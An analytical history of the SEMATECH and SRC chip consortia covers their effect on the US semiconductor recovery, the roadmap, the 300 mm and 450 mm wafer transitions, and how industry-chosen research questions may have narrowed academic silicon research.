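The third was a shift in what customers bought. American firms were strong in microprocessors and weak in memory, and microprocessors were becoming a larger part of the market. For example, if American firms have 70 percent of microprocessor sales and 20 percent of memory sales, their combined share is 40 percent when memory makes up 60 percent of the two markets. It rises to 50 percent when memory shrinks to 40 percent, even if no company has improved. Benzmiller also mentions that many people in the industry gave custom chips, and the practice of designing a chip at one company and making it at another,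 as reasons for the recovery.

SEMATECH may still have contributed to the recovery. Motorola and Intel had changed their purchasing plans in favour of American equipment, and stronger suppliers could have helped chip makers for years afterwards. But the recovery began before the consortium had produced much, which makes it hard to credit SEMATECH with all of it.

### What nobody measured

No study estimated SEMATECH's social return, which compares the full cost with the gains to everyone, including chip buyers, suppliers and rival firms. Irwin and Klenow called such an estimate essential for deciding whether to fund similar consortia, but said it would require far more detailed evidence about buyers and producers. Horrigan's results suggest that chip users may have received a large part of the benefit, and that part would not appear in chip makers' accounts.

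SIA's *Sparking Innovation* (2020) claims that each federal dollar spent on semiconductor research has added $16.50 to American output. That figure covers all federal chip research, so it is not an estimate for SEMATECH, and a consulting firm produced it for the industry's own association.

No one could observe how the American chip industry would have done without SEMATECH. Its members might have put the money into smaller joint projects, sent more of it to universities through SRC, or let some suppliers fail. Comparing members with other American companies doesn't solve the problem, because the others could buy the same improved machines. The more SEMATECH helped non-members, the smaller the difference between the two groups would be.

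The Japanese evidence is better partly because it covers many more consortia. Branstetter and Sakakibara could also use patents to measure what members discovered, whereas Irwin and Klenow mostly measured what members spent. Patents would have missed much of SEMATECH's output, such as better ways to test machines. No one measured how much of the shared research members had to repeat in-house before they could use it, a cost that economists tended to overlook, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

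These gaps will be hard to fill now. Benzmiller was told that DARPA had lost its SEMATECH records when it moved offices, and the consortium's own early records were no longer open to the public.

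## 1994 to 2015: larger wafers and SEMATECH's last years

By 1994 SEMATECH spent most of its effort helping equipment suppliers improve their machines, and it also led work on the industry's roadmap. A chip maker cannot make a new generation of chips until it has machines and materials for every step, so one late supplier can hold up all the others. The roadmap gave suppliers a shared timetable, so each could see what the rest were aiming for.

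### The roadmap

The National Advisory Council on Semiconductors, which the federal government had set up at the same time as SEMATECH, held a workshop called Microtech 2000 and published its manufacturing goals in 1992. American chip makers and their suppliers then wrote the first National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, published in 1994, and a second edition followed in 1997.

The roadmap started from the width of the lines on a chip. Each generation's lines are about 0.7 times as wide as the last one's, so a transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and a chip can hold twice as many. The roadmap then set out what each manufacturing step would need to reach that width, and by when. It gave particular attention to steps that nobody yet knew how to do, which Flamm calls "showstoppers".

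Michael Polcari of IBM described a materials problem at the National Research Council symposium. Every transistor contains a thin insulating layer, which was then about 25 angstroms thick (an angstrom is roughly the width of an atom). The schedule called for less than 20 angstroms within a few years. At about 15, the usual material leaks too much current to work, so the industry knew years ahead that it would need a new material.

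The 1994 edition of the roadmap assumed a new generation every three years, as in the past. Chip makers beat that schedule by a year when they introduced lines 250 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micron), and the 1997 edition planned for two-year intervals. Over six years, the shorter interval gives three generations instead of two, and so multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by eight instead of four.

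Suppliers had good reasons to trust the roadmap, since they and their customers had helped to write it. Chip makers also expected their rivals to keep to the dates, because customers would desert a firm that fell a generation behind. Flamm reports that companies repeatedly called for a slower pace because each generation cost so much. Later editions forecast a return to three years between generations, but the industry kept to two. Slowing down would gain a firm nothing even if its rivals did the same, and it would lose heavily if they kept going.

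This kind of coordination would normally worry antitrust authorities, but the 1984 Act that protected research consortia also sheltered the roadmap.

Flamm thinks the roadmap sped up innovation, although he adds that competition did too. He estimates that cheaper manufacturing explains about half of the fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices in the late 1990s, and that the shorter cycle explains between a sixth and a third of that half, or about 8 to 17 percent of the whole fall. The roadmap accounts for an unknown part of that share.

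The 1997 roadmap was the last national edition. Trade associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, together with SEMATECH and a Japanese consortium, then sponsored the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Suppliers already sold to chip makers everywhere, so an American timetable covered only some of their customers.

### Why nobody would go first

Chip makers can also cut costs by using larger wafers. In the mid-1990s they planned to move from wafers 200 mm across to 300 mm ones, which have 2.25 times the area. The number of chips rises by slightly more than that, because a smaller share of the wafer is wasted at the edge. By a standard approximation, a 200 mm wafer holds about 126 whole chips of two square centimetres each, and a 300 mm wafer holds about 306, or 2.4 times as many.

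The saving depends on how much more it costs to process the larger wafer. In *The I300I/J300 Joint Guidance Agreement*, Stanley Myers (1997), the president of the suppliers' trade association SEMI, wrote that he expected manufacturing costs to fall by as much as 20 to 30 percent. With 2.4 times as many chips, a saving of that size would mean that processing a 300 mm wafer costs 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as processing a 200 mm wafer.

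A chip maker has to replace almost all its equipment to get the saving. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) gives the fullest account of the change, based on interviews with people at the consortia and companies involved. An average fab in 1997 used about 40 types of machine and could not run if any type was missing. Texas Instruments built a fab for 300 mm wafers that stood empty in 1998 because suppliers had not finished all the machines.

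Each supplier therefore depended on decisions it did not control. If chip makers chose another wafer size, its machine would be useless. If they chose the size it had designed for but bought four years late, it would have to finance the development cost in the meantime. At 15 percent interest, a machine that cost $25 million to develop would then have to earn back about $44 million.

Wafers travel around a fab in carriers, and each machine takes them in through an opening called a load port. Suppliers and chip makers had used ten different carrier systems for 200 mm wafers, so chip makers had to pay for custom connections or buy from fewer suppliers. Larger wafers made the problem worse, because fabs would have to move the heavier carriers by machine. A supplier that guessed wrong about the carrier might have to redesign the front of its machine.

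In earlier changes of wafer size, one large chip maker had removed much of this uncertainty. Intel led the move to 150 mm wafers and IBM the move to 200 mm. They supplied test wafers, subsidised new machines and guaranteed orders. Both concluded that being first had cost more than it was worth, and no single company wanted to lead the move to 300 mm. Intel took two years longer than it expected to reach full production in its first 150 mm fab, and a former IBM engineer called his company's experience a "fiasco". Suppliers had spent about $1 billion developing 200 mm machines, and Ham and colleagues thought the cost for 300 mm would exceed $10 billion.

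### Two consortia for one wafer

SEMATECH was well placed to organise the move to larger wafers, but it had always been an American body and its federal money was about to end. In 1995 it decided to bring in foreign companies. Its new subsidiary, the International 300mm Initiative (I300I), had 13 founding members: six American, three European, three South Korean and one Taiwanese.

Japanese firms discussed joining the American effort but set up their own consortium, Semiconductor Leading Edge Technologies (Selete), in 1996. Its ten members made 91 percent of all Japanese chip sales. All but two of the world's 25 largest chip makers joined one consortium or the other.

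| | I300I | Selete |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $24 million | $56 million |
| Average per founding member | $1.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Main place of testing | Suppliers' own sites | Selete's clean room |
| What it tested | Single manufacturing steps | Short sequences of steps |
| Who paid for test wafers | Mostly suppliers | Selete |
| Who improved the machines | Suppliers | Suppliers and Selete |
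| Who owned new inventions | Suppliers | Selete, often jointly with the supplier |

Both consortia had learned from SEMATECH's early years and worked on machines, keeping away from their members' own manufacturing recipes. About 90 percent of I300I's technical staff were assignees. I300I tested most machines at suppliers' sites, partly because suppliers feared rivals would learn their secrets in a shared building. Selete began by testing everything in its own clean room, but later put up temporary barriers between competing machines and moved some tests to suppliers' sites.

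SEMATECH had first imagined a budget of up to $100 million a year for the initiative, but the companies it approached wanted something cheaper. Ham and colleagues link this to the state of the American and Japanese industries. American chip makers were doing well in 1995, while Japanese firms were losing the memory market to Korean and Taiwanese rivals and were willing to pay for a larger effort. The Japanese government also funded a separate consortium on more advanced techniques, which rented space from Selete.

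### One set of instructions for suppliers

Suppliers would have gained little if the two consortia had asked for different machines. Five Japanese industry bodies formed a group called J300 in 1994 to work on standards for 300 mm wafers. The World Semiconductor Council, an international industry body, agreed at its first meeting in 1997 that I300I would exchange information with J300 and Selete, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *300mm Standardization Activities*.

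In July 1997, after a year of joint work, I300I and J300 issued 33 pages of instructions on behalf of 23 chip makers, as Semiconductor Digest reported in *One book for 300 mm* (1997). The two groups asked suppliers to put load ports on only one side of each machine, at a standard position, and to make any supplier's carrier fit any other supplier's port. A carrier would hold 13 or 25 wafers, spaced 10 mm apart. People could still load machines by hand, but every machine also had to work with automatic transport.

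The two groups could not agree on whether to carry wafers in open cassettes or in closed boxes that protect them from dust. They kept both but required them to work with the same load port, so a supplier could design one machine for every customer without waiting for the groups to choose.

Myers called this the first time that consortia had led a move to a larger wafer. But the instructions were not binding. I300I's members repeatedly announced that they would buy only machines that met the standards, but Ham and colleagues expected that some might still order custom equipment to improve a particular step. A company cannot make its rivals keep such a promise and can rely only on the suppliers' own interest in refusing special orders.

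### Testing machines together

I300I's members agreed on one method for testing machines. Without it, a supplier might have had to prove the same machine to 13 customers in 13 different ways. I300I's engineers first went through a long checklist with the supplier to judge how close the machine was to being production-ready. They then based the number of wafers and the length of the test on that judgment, and put only the more mature machines through a marathon run. This saved wafers when 300 mm wafers were scarce and expensive.

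I300I ran 64 demonstrations between the start of 1997 and its close in mid-1999. *300 mm Moves into the Next Century* (Bakashi, Youngson and Goodall, 1999) is its staff's own account. Of 36 machines that the checklist rated nearly ready, only four failed the marathon. I300I had tested 30 of the 38 types of machine required for a typical process with lines 180 nanometres wide. By August 1999 its parent expected to have supported the passage of nearly 40 international standards.

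Most types of 300 mm machine broke down no more often than the 200 mm machines already used in production, but they met only a little over half of the members' targets for processing quality. Bakashi and colleagues judged them ready for trial production lines but not yet for cheap mass production.

Chip makers kept running their own tests alongside the shared ones. One supplier complained in 1998 that every chip maker would still evaluate the machines for itself, and that the consortium's tests were a waste while the standards kept changing. Members presumably needed their own tests because each had its own process. The shared results were most useful for ruling out machines not worth testing further.

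### Who paid, and why the wafers came late

Suppliers paid for most of the work, spending about $4 billion on 300 mm machines by mid-1998. I300I's members had by then paid the consortium roughly $50 million, a little over 1 percent of the suppliers' total. Members' dues averaged $1.8 million a year, while a supplier spent $25 million or more developing one machine.

Suppliers would recover this money only when chip makers placed orders. In November 1997 chip makers expected seven trial lines to be running in 1998 and full production to start in 2000. By the summer of 1998 none of the trial lines was running, and chip makers had put off full production until 2002.

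One reason was a slump in chip sales that began in 1997, made worse by the Asian financial crisis. Companies with idle fabs had no reason to build new ones. Samsung and LG Semicon left I300I at the end of 1997, citing the crisis.

The other main reason was the roadmap's faster schedule. When lines shrink from 250 to 180 nanometres, a chip takes up about 52 percent of its former area, so a wafer holds almost twice as many chips. Chip makers could get nearly the same increase in output from one early shrink as from a new wafer size, without replacing the whole fab. The faster schedule also made the first 300 mm machines out of date. I300I had tested them at 250 and then 180 nanometres, but by 1999 it was clear that some production fabs would start at 130.

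Chip makers also faced less competitive pressure to adopt larger wafers than to shrink line widths. Customers can tell that a chip is slower than a rival's, but they do not care what size of wafer it came from. A firm that waited to adopt larger wafers gave up only a cost saving, which was small while its existing fabs were half empty.

Suppliers that had met the original dates suffered most. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron together held $1.2 billion of unsold 300 mm equipment, according to the analyst Dan Hutcheson in Chip History's *300mm Semiconductor Wafers and the revolution that almost wasn't* (1998). He reported that suppliers also objected to providing the wafers for tests, which cost $1 million to $2 million per machine, and that Applied Materials was about to leave I300I. Chip makers suspected that the suppliers were exaggerating, and pointed out that three Applied Materials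 executives were among the ten best paid in Silicon Valley.

Hutcheson wrote to provoke, and one reader accused him of shouting fire in a crowded theatre. Others disputed his view that Selete was doing better. Ham and colleagues agree with him about the suppliers' losses, but they found that Selete's members had lost more than I300I's because they were paying to run a 300 mm clean room that nobody yet needed.

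Senior executives from both sides met in July 1998. Applied Materials stayed in the initiative, and the chip makers agreed to look at new ways to pay for the work and to reconsider the schedule, according to Chip History's *300mm Semiconductor Wafers get a reprieve* (1998). Suppliers had also begun to design "bridge tools", which could process 200 mm wafers immediately and 300 mm wafers after an upgrade. These were a partial remedy because suppliers could sell them without waiting for the rest of the industry.

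Advanced production moved to 300 mm in the early 2000s. The Japanese museum credits the standards with giving chip makers a wider choice of suppliers and reducing suppliers' costs, but does not say by how much. The delay was costly partly because the consortia had persuaded so many companies to aim for the same date. When one company led, its mistakes mostly affected only itself, but Ham and colleagues point out that an industry-wide plan can expose every company to the same surprise.

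### The 450 mm wafer

The next step was 450 mm wafers, which again offered 2.25 times the area. The international roadmap at one point scheduled them for 2012. SEMATECH's manufacturing subsidiary began discussing the change with suppliers, and an executive told ABC News (*Industry Ready for 450mm Wafers, Exec Says*) that nobody could build a factory until all the suppliers were aligned. A later programme, G450C, continued the work. Its staff and partners were still optimistic in 2013, when Wang, Collison and colleagues reported in *Opportunities and challenges of the 450mm transition* that cooperation was lowering the cost of tools and wafers. Chip makers never built a production fab for 450 mm wafers.

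Technical difficulty does not seem to have been the main cause. According to an article by the chip-design software company Cadence, a full set of 450 mm equipment appeared to exist, but chip makers had no enthusiasm for paying for a fab. A lack of coordination is not a good explanation either, because the industry had a consortium, a roadmap and experience from the move to 300 mm.

According to Cadence, the big problem was that suppliers could not see how they would recover their investment. If a 450 mm machine processes as many wafers an hour as a 300 mm machine and costs 1.3 times as much, the limit chip makers had set for the increase in capital costs at 300 mm, a chip maker needs only 44 machines for the same area of silicon that used to need 100. The supplier's revenue therefore falls by 42 percent, even though it has paid to develop the new machine.

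Suppliers had faced the same problem with 300 mm, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Slower growth may have made the difference. A supplier's revenue recovers in about six years if chip makers need 10 percent more silicon every year, but takes about eleven if they need 5 percent more. In 2010, SEMATECH's chief executive, Dan Armbrust, named slowing growth in chip sales as one of the industry's main problems and said he expected more mergers among chip makers. Besides remembering 1998, suppliers could therefore expect a slower recovery and fewer customers.

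Larger wafers were probably also worth less than before. A lithography machine prints a wafer one small patch at a time, so a wafer with twice the area takes about twice as long. The more a chip's cost depends on lithography, the less a chip maker saves from larger wafers. Chip makers and suppliers also had to pay for a new kind of lithography, which SEMATECH expected to arrive before 2015.

### SEMATECH without federal money

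Sources date the end of federal funding for SEMATECH to either 1996 or 1997, probably because fiscal 1996 was the last year the government paid and 1997 the first year it did not. By then SEMATECH's members and DARPA had each contributed about $850 million. Gordon Moore recalled that the industry had decided it was no longer appropriate to ask for federal money. According to Ham and colleagues, Congress had also grown more sceptical of such programmes, and American chip makers had recovered.

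SEMATECH's budget averaged $180 million a year in 1995 and 1996, half of it public, and $160 million a year in 1997 and 1998, all of it private. Private funding rose from about $90 million to $160 million a year, although foreign companies paid some of the increase. Flamm and Wang take this as evidence that members thought SEMATECH was worth the money. It is better evidence than a survey, because the companies were spending their own money and could leave.

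SEMATECH may still have needed public money to start. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who took part in the National Research Council symposium, thought it unlikely that the consortium could have started without it, because government involvement made most companies feel they could not stay out. David Mowery agreed that federal money had helped get companies to commit, but asked whether it had to last eight or nine years. A shorter grant or a loan might have worked as well.

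In 1998 SEMATECH set up International SEMATECH, a subsidiary in which its American members worked with five companies from Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. No Japanese company joined. Its projects covered lithography and safety as well as 300 mm wafers. Some in Washington objected that foreign firms would benefit from research that American taxpayers had funded, so SEMATECH required foreign members to get written permission before using unpublished data from the years of federal funding. In 1999 the whole consortium reorganised as International SEMATECH, and in 2004 it went back to the name SEMATECH.

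SEMATECH also began to sell access to parts of its work. A new subsidiary for manufacturing methods admitted companies that did not want, or could not have, access to the most advanced research. By about 2007 SEMATECH had nine full members, and six more companies, including three Japanese firms, belonged only to the subsidiary. In 2005 it advertised its fab to equipment suppliers as a place to develop their products (SEMATECH press release, 2005).

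### The 540 percent claim

Around 2006 Randy Goodall, a SEMATECH director, claimed that the consortium had given its members a 540 percent annual return and $2 billion in value over five years. *SEMATECH's collaborative model*, in Silicon Semiconductor, reports these figures but not how SEMATECH calculated them.

The 540 percent return and the $2 billion of value are hard to reconcile with SEMATECH's budget. A return of 540 percent means each dollar brings back $6.40, so $2 billion of value would come from about $310 million in dues, or $62 million a year over five years. Flamm's comparison with a Belgian research centre implies that SEMATECH's budget in 2005 was about $140 million. State subsidies and other income could explain part of the gap.

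The result also depends on what SEMATECH counted as value. Suppose ten members split the cost of a $10 million project equally. If each counts the full $10 million as research it did not have to pay for, each appears to earn a 900 percent return on its $1 million share. That saving is real only if every member would otherwise have done the whole project alone. Unless we know how SEMATECH calculated the return, the claim is mainly evidence of how it presented itself to companies that had to justify their dues.

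### Albany and the end

By the mid-2000s chip makers had other places to do joint research. The Belgian centre, IMEC, had about twice SEMATECH's budget and let companies choose which projects to pay for, while SEMATECH's members all funded a common programme. IBM ran an alliance in New York, and its partners sent engineers there. A third group shared a laboratory at Crolles in France. Six of SEMATECH's nine full members took part in the IBM or French group.

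Regional governments paid for much of this research in the hope of attracting factories and jobs. Texas and New York both subsidised SEMATECH's facilities. The consortium still had its offices in Austin in 2010 and later moved to Albany, New York.

SEMATECH was also running out of companies to recruit. Moore had been disappointed that almost no American chip makers joined after the founders, even though the number of such companies had grown quickly. Many of the newer ones designed chips and paid others to manufacture them. In 2010 SEMATECH began trying to recruit these companies, and Qualcomm joined a project on masks for the new lithography (Tech Design Forum, *Bringing fabless players into manufacturing research*, 2010). Armbrust expected mergers to leave only three or four main manufacturing platforms.

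As membership shrank, the remaining companies also had less reason to share costs. Ten companies that split a $100 million project pay $10 million each, while four pay $25 million each and can more easily make their own arrangements with a supplier. Large members left, and SEMATECH ended in 2015. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, which had no factory to maintain, continued after that.

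## What industry-set questions did to academic research

Economists who studied the chip consortia mostly asked what member firms gained. The consortia may have harmed universities in ways that did not appear in those firms' accounts. SRC paid for much of the academic research on silicon, and its members chose the problems it would fund. Professors who depended on that money had a reason to drop questions that did not interest chip makers.

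### The case against the list

A professor in the mid-1990s might have chosen between two problems. One was a better insulating layer for the transistors that chip makers planned to build in five years. The other was a new kind of switch that might replace the transistor in 25 years, if it worked at all. The insulator matched a problem on SRC's list, but the switch fit the list only loosely.

The professor has to support a doctoral student for several years, but SRC commits money for one year at a time. Suppose company reviewers renew 90 percent of projects like the insulator each year and 60 percent of projects like the switch. A three-year project needs two renewals, so the insulator has an 81 percent chance of lasting three years and the switch a 36 percent chance. These rates are invented, but the insulator is the safer choice for the student whenever its renewal rate is higher.

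The student who studies the insulator also meets engineers from member companies, who may later offer the student a job. Professors can gain recognition through the awards that SRC and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) give them every year. SIA's *Professors from Cornell University and University of Michigan to Be Honored* (2025) lists Huili Grace Xing of Cornell, who had earlier worked on SRC-funded research at Notre Dame, as one of that year's winners. SRC honours people whose work it knows, and a professor in an unfashionable field has less chance of becoming known to it.

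Even if everyone acts sensibly and in good faith, the field may end up with too few people working on questions that industry did not set. The American Association of University Professors makes a broader version of this argument in its *Statement on Corporate Funding*. It warns that where one corporation dominates a department's finances, it may weaken peer review, including in promotion decisions, and distort the priorities of graduate education. SRC represents many companies, so no single firm can dictate its agenda. But a professor whose proposal the members reject cannot as easily take it to a competing chip maker, since most of the large ones are already members.

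### From a list to a field's agenda

SRC's member companies paid only about $37 million a year in fees in the late 1990s, according to *Taking Moore's Law Into the Next Century* (1999). The industry's list of research questions influenced more research than those fees paid for, partly because some students who worked on the questions became professors.

Suppose half of the professors in a field work on listed problems, and each of them trains twice as many students as a colleague working on something else. A third of the professors then retire, and universities replace them with graduates chosen at random, who keep working on the kind of problem they trained on. The share of professors working on listed problems rises from 50 to 56 percent, and after another round to 61 percent, although nobody has changed subject.

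The roadmap spread the chip industry's priorities further. Khan's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Moore's Wall* (2017), reports that SRC reorganised its research programme to match the chapters of the 1994 roadmap, and that academics often cited the roadmap in grant applications. Khan concludes that the roadmap drew academic research toward the industry's most pressing short-term problems. One of his sources is Robert Burger, SRC's longtime chief scientist, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate this effect.

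Industry engineers also helped to judge research that SRC did not fund. From 2004, under an agreement with the National Science Foundation (NSF), researchers chosen by SRC reviewed relevant proposals to an NSF programme on silicon nanoelectronics, so a professor who had never applied to SRC might still need to persuade its members' engineers. SRC gave some of the winning projects extra money.

The influence eventually reached federal policy. The first aim of the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, SRC's search for a successor to the transistor, was to find a way to represent information other than by electric charge. In 2010 the federal nanotechnology programme announced an electronics plan with, by Khan's account, the same first aim. Federal agencies reported spending about $90 million a year on nanoelectronics between 2011 and 2015, compared with roughly $20 million a year for SRC's initiative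 from all sources. Companies did not set this direction alone, however, because NSF and SRC had jointly organised the workshops behind it.

SRC was open about this. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Sumney and Cavin, 2010) describes what SRC sponsors as "precompetitive and targeted university research". An NSF award summary on Grantome describes the initiative as using industry's expertise to "inform and shape academic research". SRC and its critics agree that companies influenced what professors studied, but disagree about whether the field lost anything valuable as a result.

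### What happened among chip researchers

Khan's thesis gives the most detailed evidence on SRC. It draws on 50 interviews, about 70 hours of observing meetings, and SRC's archives, including its records of contracts and people. Almost all the professors he interviewed had worked on SRC-funded research. People who had given up on SRC, or never applied, would probably have told him more about what the list excluded.

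Even so, he found that academics with SRC grants had grown frustrated by the mid-1990s at how little freedom the grants gave them. SRC responded in part by setting up longer-range university centres, where professors had more say over the direction of the work. The frustration was probably real and fairly widespread, since SRC changed its funding model in response, but it does not show that the professors would have chosen very different topics.

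In 1999 SRC asked a Cornell research centre that had been working on very small conventional transistors to look for a technology to replace them. Cornell proposed combining devices that switch single electrons with ordinary silicon circuits. SRC rejected the proposal, partly because reviewers thought it was not ambitious enough. The centre's own report described "uncertainty and turmoil among faculty and students".

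The Cornell episode counts against the idea that companies would pay only for research close to their current products, because the professors were more cautious than their sponsor. It also shows how closely an academic centre could follow its sponsor. Cornell changed direction mid-year at SRC's request and then did not get the money.

Something similar happened on a larger scale when chip makers launched the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative in 2005. They wanted a switch that was not a field-effect transistor (FET), the standard type in almost every chip. They chose professors who knew the industry well to lead the initiative's university centres. Two of them, Kang Wang and Sanjay Banerjee, had each received more than 25 SRC contracts. Jeff Welser of IBM, the initiative's founding director, told Khan that for the first couple of years "everything they showed us was an FET", made from various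 new materials.

Welser blamed the industry. Professors had learned from years of SRC reviews that companies would call a distant idea ridiculous, and they did not believe the companies had changed their minds. If he is right, research narrowed partly because professors held back distant ideas, and that can change fairly quickly once they trust the sponsor. The narrowing takes much longer to undo if professors have spent two decades training students in one technology.

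In 2011 the initiative's leaders also narrowed the search for a new switch, asking the centres to concentrate on fewer devices. The centre based in Albany went from 21 lead researchers at 11 universities, working on four device concepts, to 14 at seven universities, working on two. The method of comparison may have been unfair to some devices. Khan notes that the initiative's tests scored new devices on tasks that silicon transistors already do well, which could undervalue a device whose advantage was new, such as keeping its state when the power is off.

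Meanwhile, research on alternatives continued with government funding. The Office of Naval Research had funded work on extremely small devices since 1978, and DARPA ran a programme on alternatives to conventional silicon chips through the 1990s. When Texas Instruments closed its central laboratory, researchers who had worked on devices that exploit quantum effects moved to universities, where many continued with DARPA's support. In 1999 and 2000 SRC made its first small grants for novel devices. The recipients included Mark Reed at Yale and Konstantin Likharev at Stony Brook, who had continued their careers while working outside the industry's list, on subjects DARPA had already supported.

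When planners from Intel and IBM surveyed NSF-funded university centres around 2004, they found that many parts of their radical agenda already existed there, and they credited uncoordinated, curiosity-driven research. Many of the researchers who later joined the initiative had never worked with SRC. This suggests that the narrowing was strongest among SRC's regular grant-holders, and that government funding preserved more variety in the wider field. Chip makers could draw on ideas that their own list would probably not have produced.

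The historian Cyrus Mody describes a less direct influence. *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (Mody, 2016) follows several groups affected by the steady shrinking of chips, including scientists who hoped to build computers from single molecules. *Scholars Award*, his summary of the project, lists the emergence of research communities devoted to radical alternatives to silicon among the effects of the industry's progress. The chip makers' schedule thus led some academics to look for alternatives to silicon, while giving others a reason to stay with it.

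### What studies of other fields found

Evidence about industry money in general is less useful for judging SRC, because most companies that sponsor academics do not draw up a shared list of research problems with their competitors. Some of it still supports the critics. According to UC Davis' *Do Funding Sources Shape Research, Stifle Communication?*, David Blumenthal and colleagues reported in 1996 that life scientists with industry research ties were twice as likely as others to say they had considered commercial matters when choosing topics. The ratio does not show how common this was, and scientists who already had commercial interests may have sought out company money, instead of acquiring those interests from the sponsor.

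*Unintended consequences of cooperative research* (Behrens and Gray, 2001) examined how industry sponsorship affects the climate for academic freedom among graduate students. Academic freedom is a separate question from the narrowing of research, because a student may be free to publish everything, criticise the sponsor and choose any method, and still spend five years on a problem that a company picked.

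The sociologist James Evans reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the critics. In *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010), the University of Chicago's account of his work, he says that governments sponsor refinements in busy areas of science while companies support "pioneering activity into unknown, sometimes desolate, scientific territory". His evidence came from research on *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that biologists use as a model.

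According to AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science*, academics normally earn credit by working within a theory and refining it. Companies care little about theory, so scientists who work with them try things that no theory suggested and spread their effort over more subjects. Evans thought that if government support shrank, this could go too far, and science could lose deep theoretical understanding and the patient work of confirming results.

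Silicon research in the 1990s looks almost like the reverse, with companies paying for refinements and government agencies paying for unconventional devices. The roadmap may explain the difference. A company that sponsors a plant biologist may be happy with any useful surprise, whereas SRC's members already knew which obstacles they had to overcome to make the next generation of chips. Rivals can also agree more easily to fund work on an obstacle they all face than on a gamble that appeals to only one of them. If so, a single company's money could broaden a field while a consortium's narrowed it, but one field of biology and one industry are too few cases to establish that.

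### Three replies in SRC's defence

SRC's defenders can argue that its questions did little to narrow academic silicon research because there was little of it before 1982. This is largely true of manufacturing. Khan found that universities did little manufacturing research when SRC began, and SRC put the word "sciences" in the name of its manufacturing programme partly to make the subject more appealing to academics. In manufacturing, SRC's list widened the range of subjects professors studied.

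The reply is weaker for semiconductors as a whole. *Academic centers and/as industrial consortia in American microelectronics research* (2017), also by Mody, reports that academic centres with close ties to chip makers began to multiply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, slightly before the first industrial consortia. Universities also received federal money for semiconductor research, mainly from the Defense Department, though SRC complained in 1983 that this research was increasingly unrelated to commercial needs. So professors were already working on questions set by others, and companies already influenced some of those questions. Even if there had been no academic research to narrow in 1982, there was a good deal by 1994, when SRC began to follow the roadmap.

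Policymakers in the 1980s worried that academic engineering was too distant from industry. According to the ERC Association's *Industrial Collaboration and Advancing Technology*, NSF started its Engineering Research Centers that decade partly to restore the link to industry that academic engineering had largely lost after the Second World War. Another chapter of the same history, *Research*, says that American engineering schools had become "too theoretical and too analytical". The government therefore wanted some movement toward industry's problems, and some would probably have happened without SRC.

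SRC's second defence is its students' employment. Most went on to member companies or academia, so their training was evidently useful. But students who all learned the same technology would also find jobs easily while companies still wanted it. Employment figures show that the list matched demand, but they are little help in judging which ideas went unexplored. Member firms ran into this problem when they wanted something other than an FET and their usual professors kept proposing FETs.

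Defenders also point out that members chose among proposals researchers had written, rather than handing out assignments. Professors decided how to approach a problem, and could sometimes interest a company in a method it had not considered. They had less freedom to choose the problem, since an outline had to name the listed needs it would address. At Cornell the professors wrote the proposal, but SRC had decided what it should be about. The defence is stronger for NSF projects to which SRC contributed a small share. NSF paid 90 percent of the cost, and the projects were more varied than those at the initiative's own centres.

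### A comparison that could show narrowing

Testing the charge requires a measure of variety. A simple one is the chance that two papers picked at random deal with different topics, which is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each topic's share of the papers. If half the papers are on one topic and half on another, the chance is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

The measure has to be calculated for the field as well as for each professor. Suppose ten professors each publish on a single topic, and each topic is different. Each professor scores 0, but the field scores 0.9. If all ten instead divide their papers equally between the same two topics, each professor scores 0.5 and so does the field. A funder could therefore make every professor more specialised while the field became more varied.

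A researcher could compare professors who narrowly won an SRC contract with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. Following their papers from five years before the decision to ten years after it would show whether the winners' topics moved closer to the list and to one another's.

This would probably understate the effect, because the losers had also written proposals to suit the list and might try again the next year. It would also help to compare silicon with another chip material, such as gallium arsenide, which DARPA was trying to commercialise in the 1980s. If silicon research became less varied after 1982, or after SRC adopted the roadmap's structure, while research on the other material did not, the list would be a plausible cause. But the Defense Department had its own priorities, so gallium arsenide would show how a different sponsor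 affected a field, not what professors would have done if left alone.

Khan had some of the material for such a study. He used SRC's databases to identify influential people, trace researchers' earlier ties to SRC, and count the projects at each centre, but he did not compare the topics of professors with and without SRC money. The lists of needs could also help. If papers on a problem usually multiplied before it appeared on a list, the members were probably following the professors, but if they multiplied only afterwards, the reverse is more likely.

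## 1988 to 2026: university research centres paid for by industry and DARPA

SRC's ordinary contracts each pay for a small project on one listed problem. From 1988 SRC also administered a larger scheme, the SEMATECH Centers of Excellence, in which SEMATECH paid universities to specialise in one part of chip manufacturing. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH reported in 1989 that SEMATECH would share the cost of this research with the universities.

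Fitch's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control* reports centres at 14 universities and one government laboratory by about 1995. They worked on problems that SEMATECH's members already had in their fabs, including lithography, measurement, the wiring between transistors, and ways to raise yield quickly in a new process. It is unclear when the last centre closed, but by the mid-1990s the government was moving its money from this kind of work to longer-range research, and SEMATECH had announced that it would stop taking federal money.

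### Two plans for longer-range centres

Congress replaced the council that had advised on SEMATECH with the Semiconductor Technology Council, which first met in November 1994. A senior Pentagon official and Craig Barrett, Intel's chief operating officer, led it jointly. According to the council's *First Annual Report* (1996), companies had cut back their own long-range research, and universities were not filling the gap because they could no longer afford up-to-date equipment, which chip makers replaced about every three years. Many professors relied on computer simulations because they could not make the devices they were studying.

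The industry estimated that about $450 million of necessary research had no funding in 1996. At least $150 million of that research suited universities, but they had the capacity to do only a third of it, so money alone would not have closed the gap. The council recommended a joint fund of at least $60 million a year, with industry paying 60 percent and the government 40 percent.

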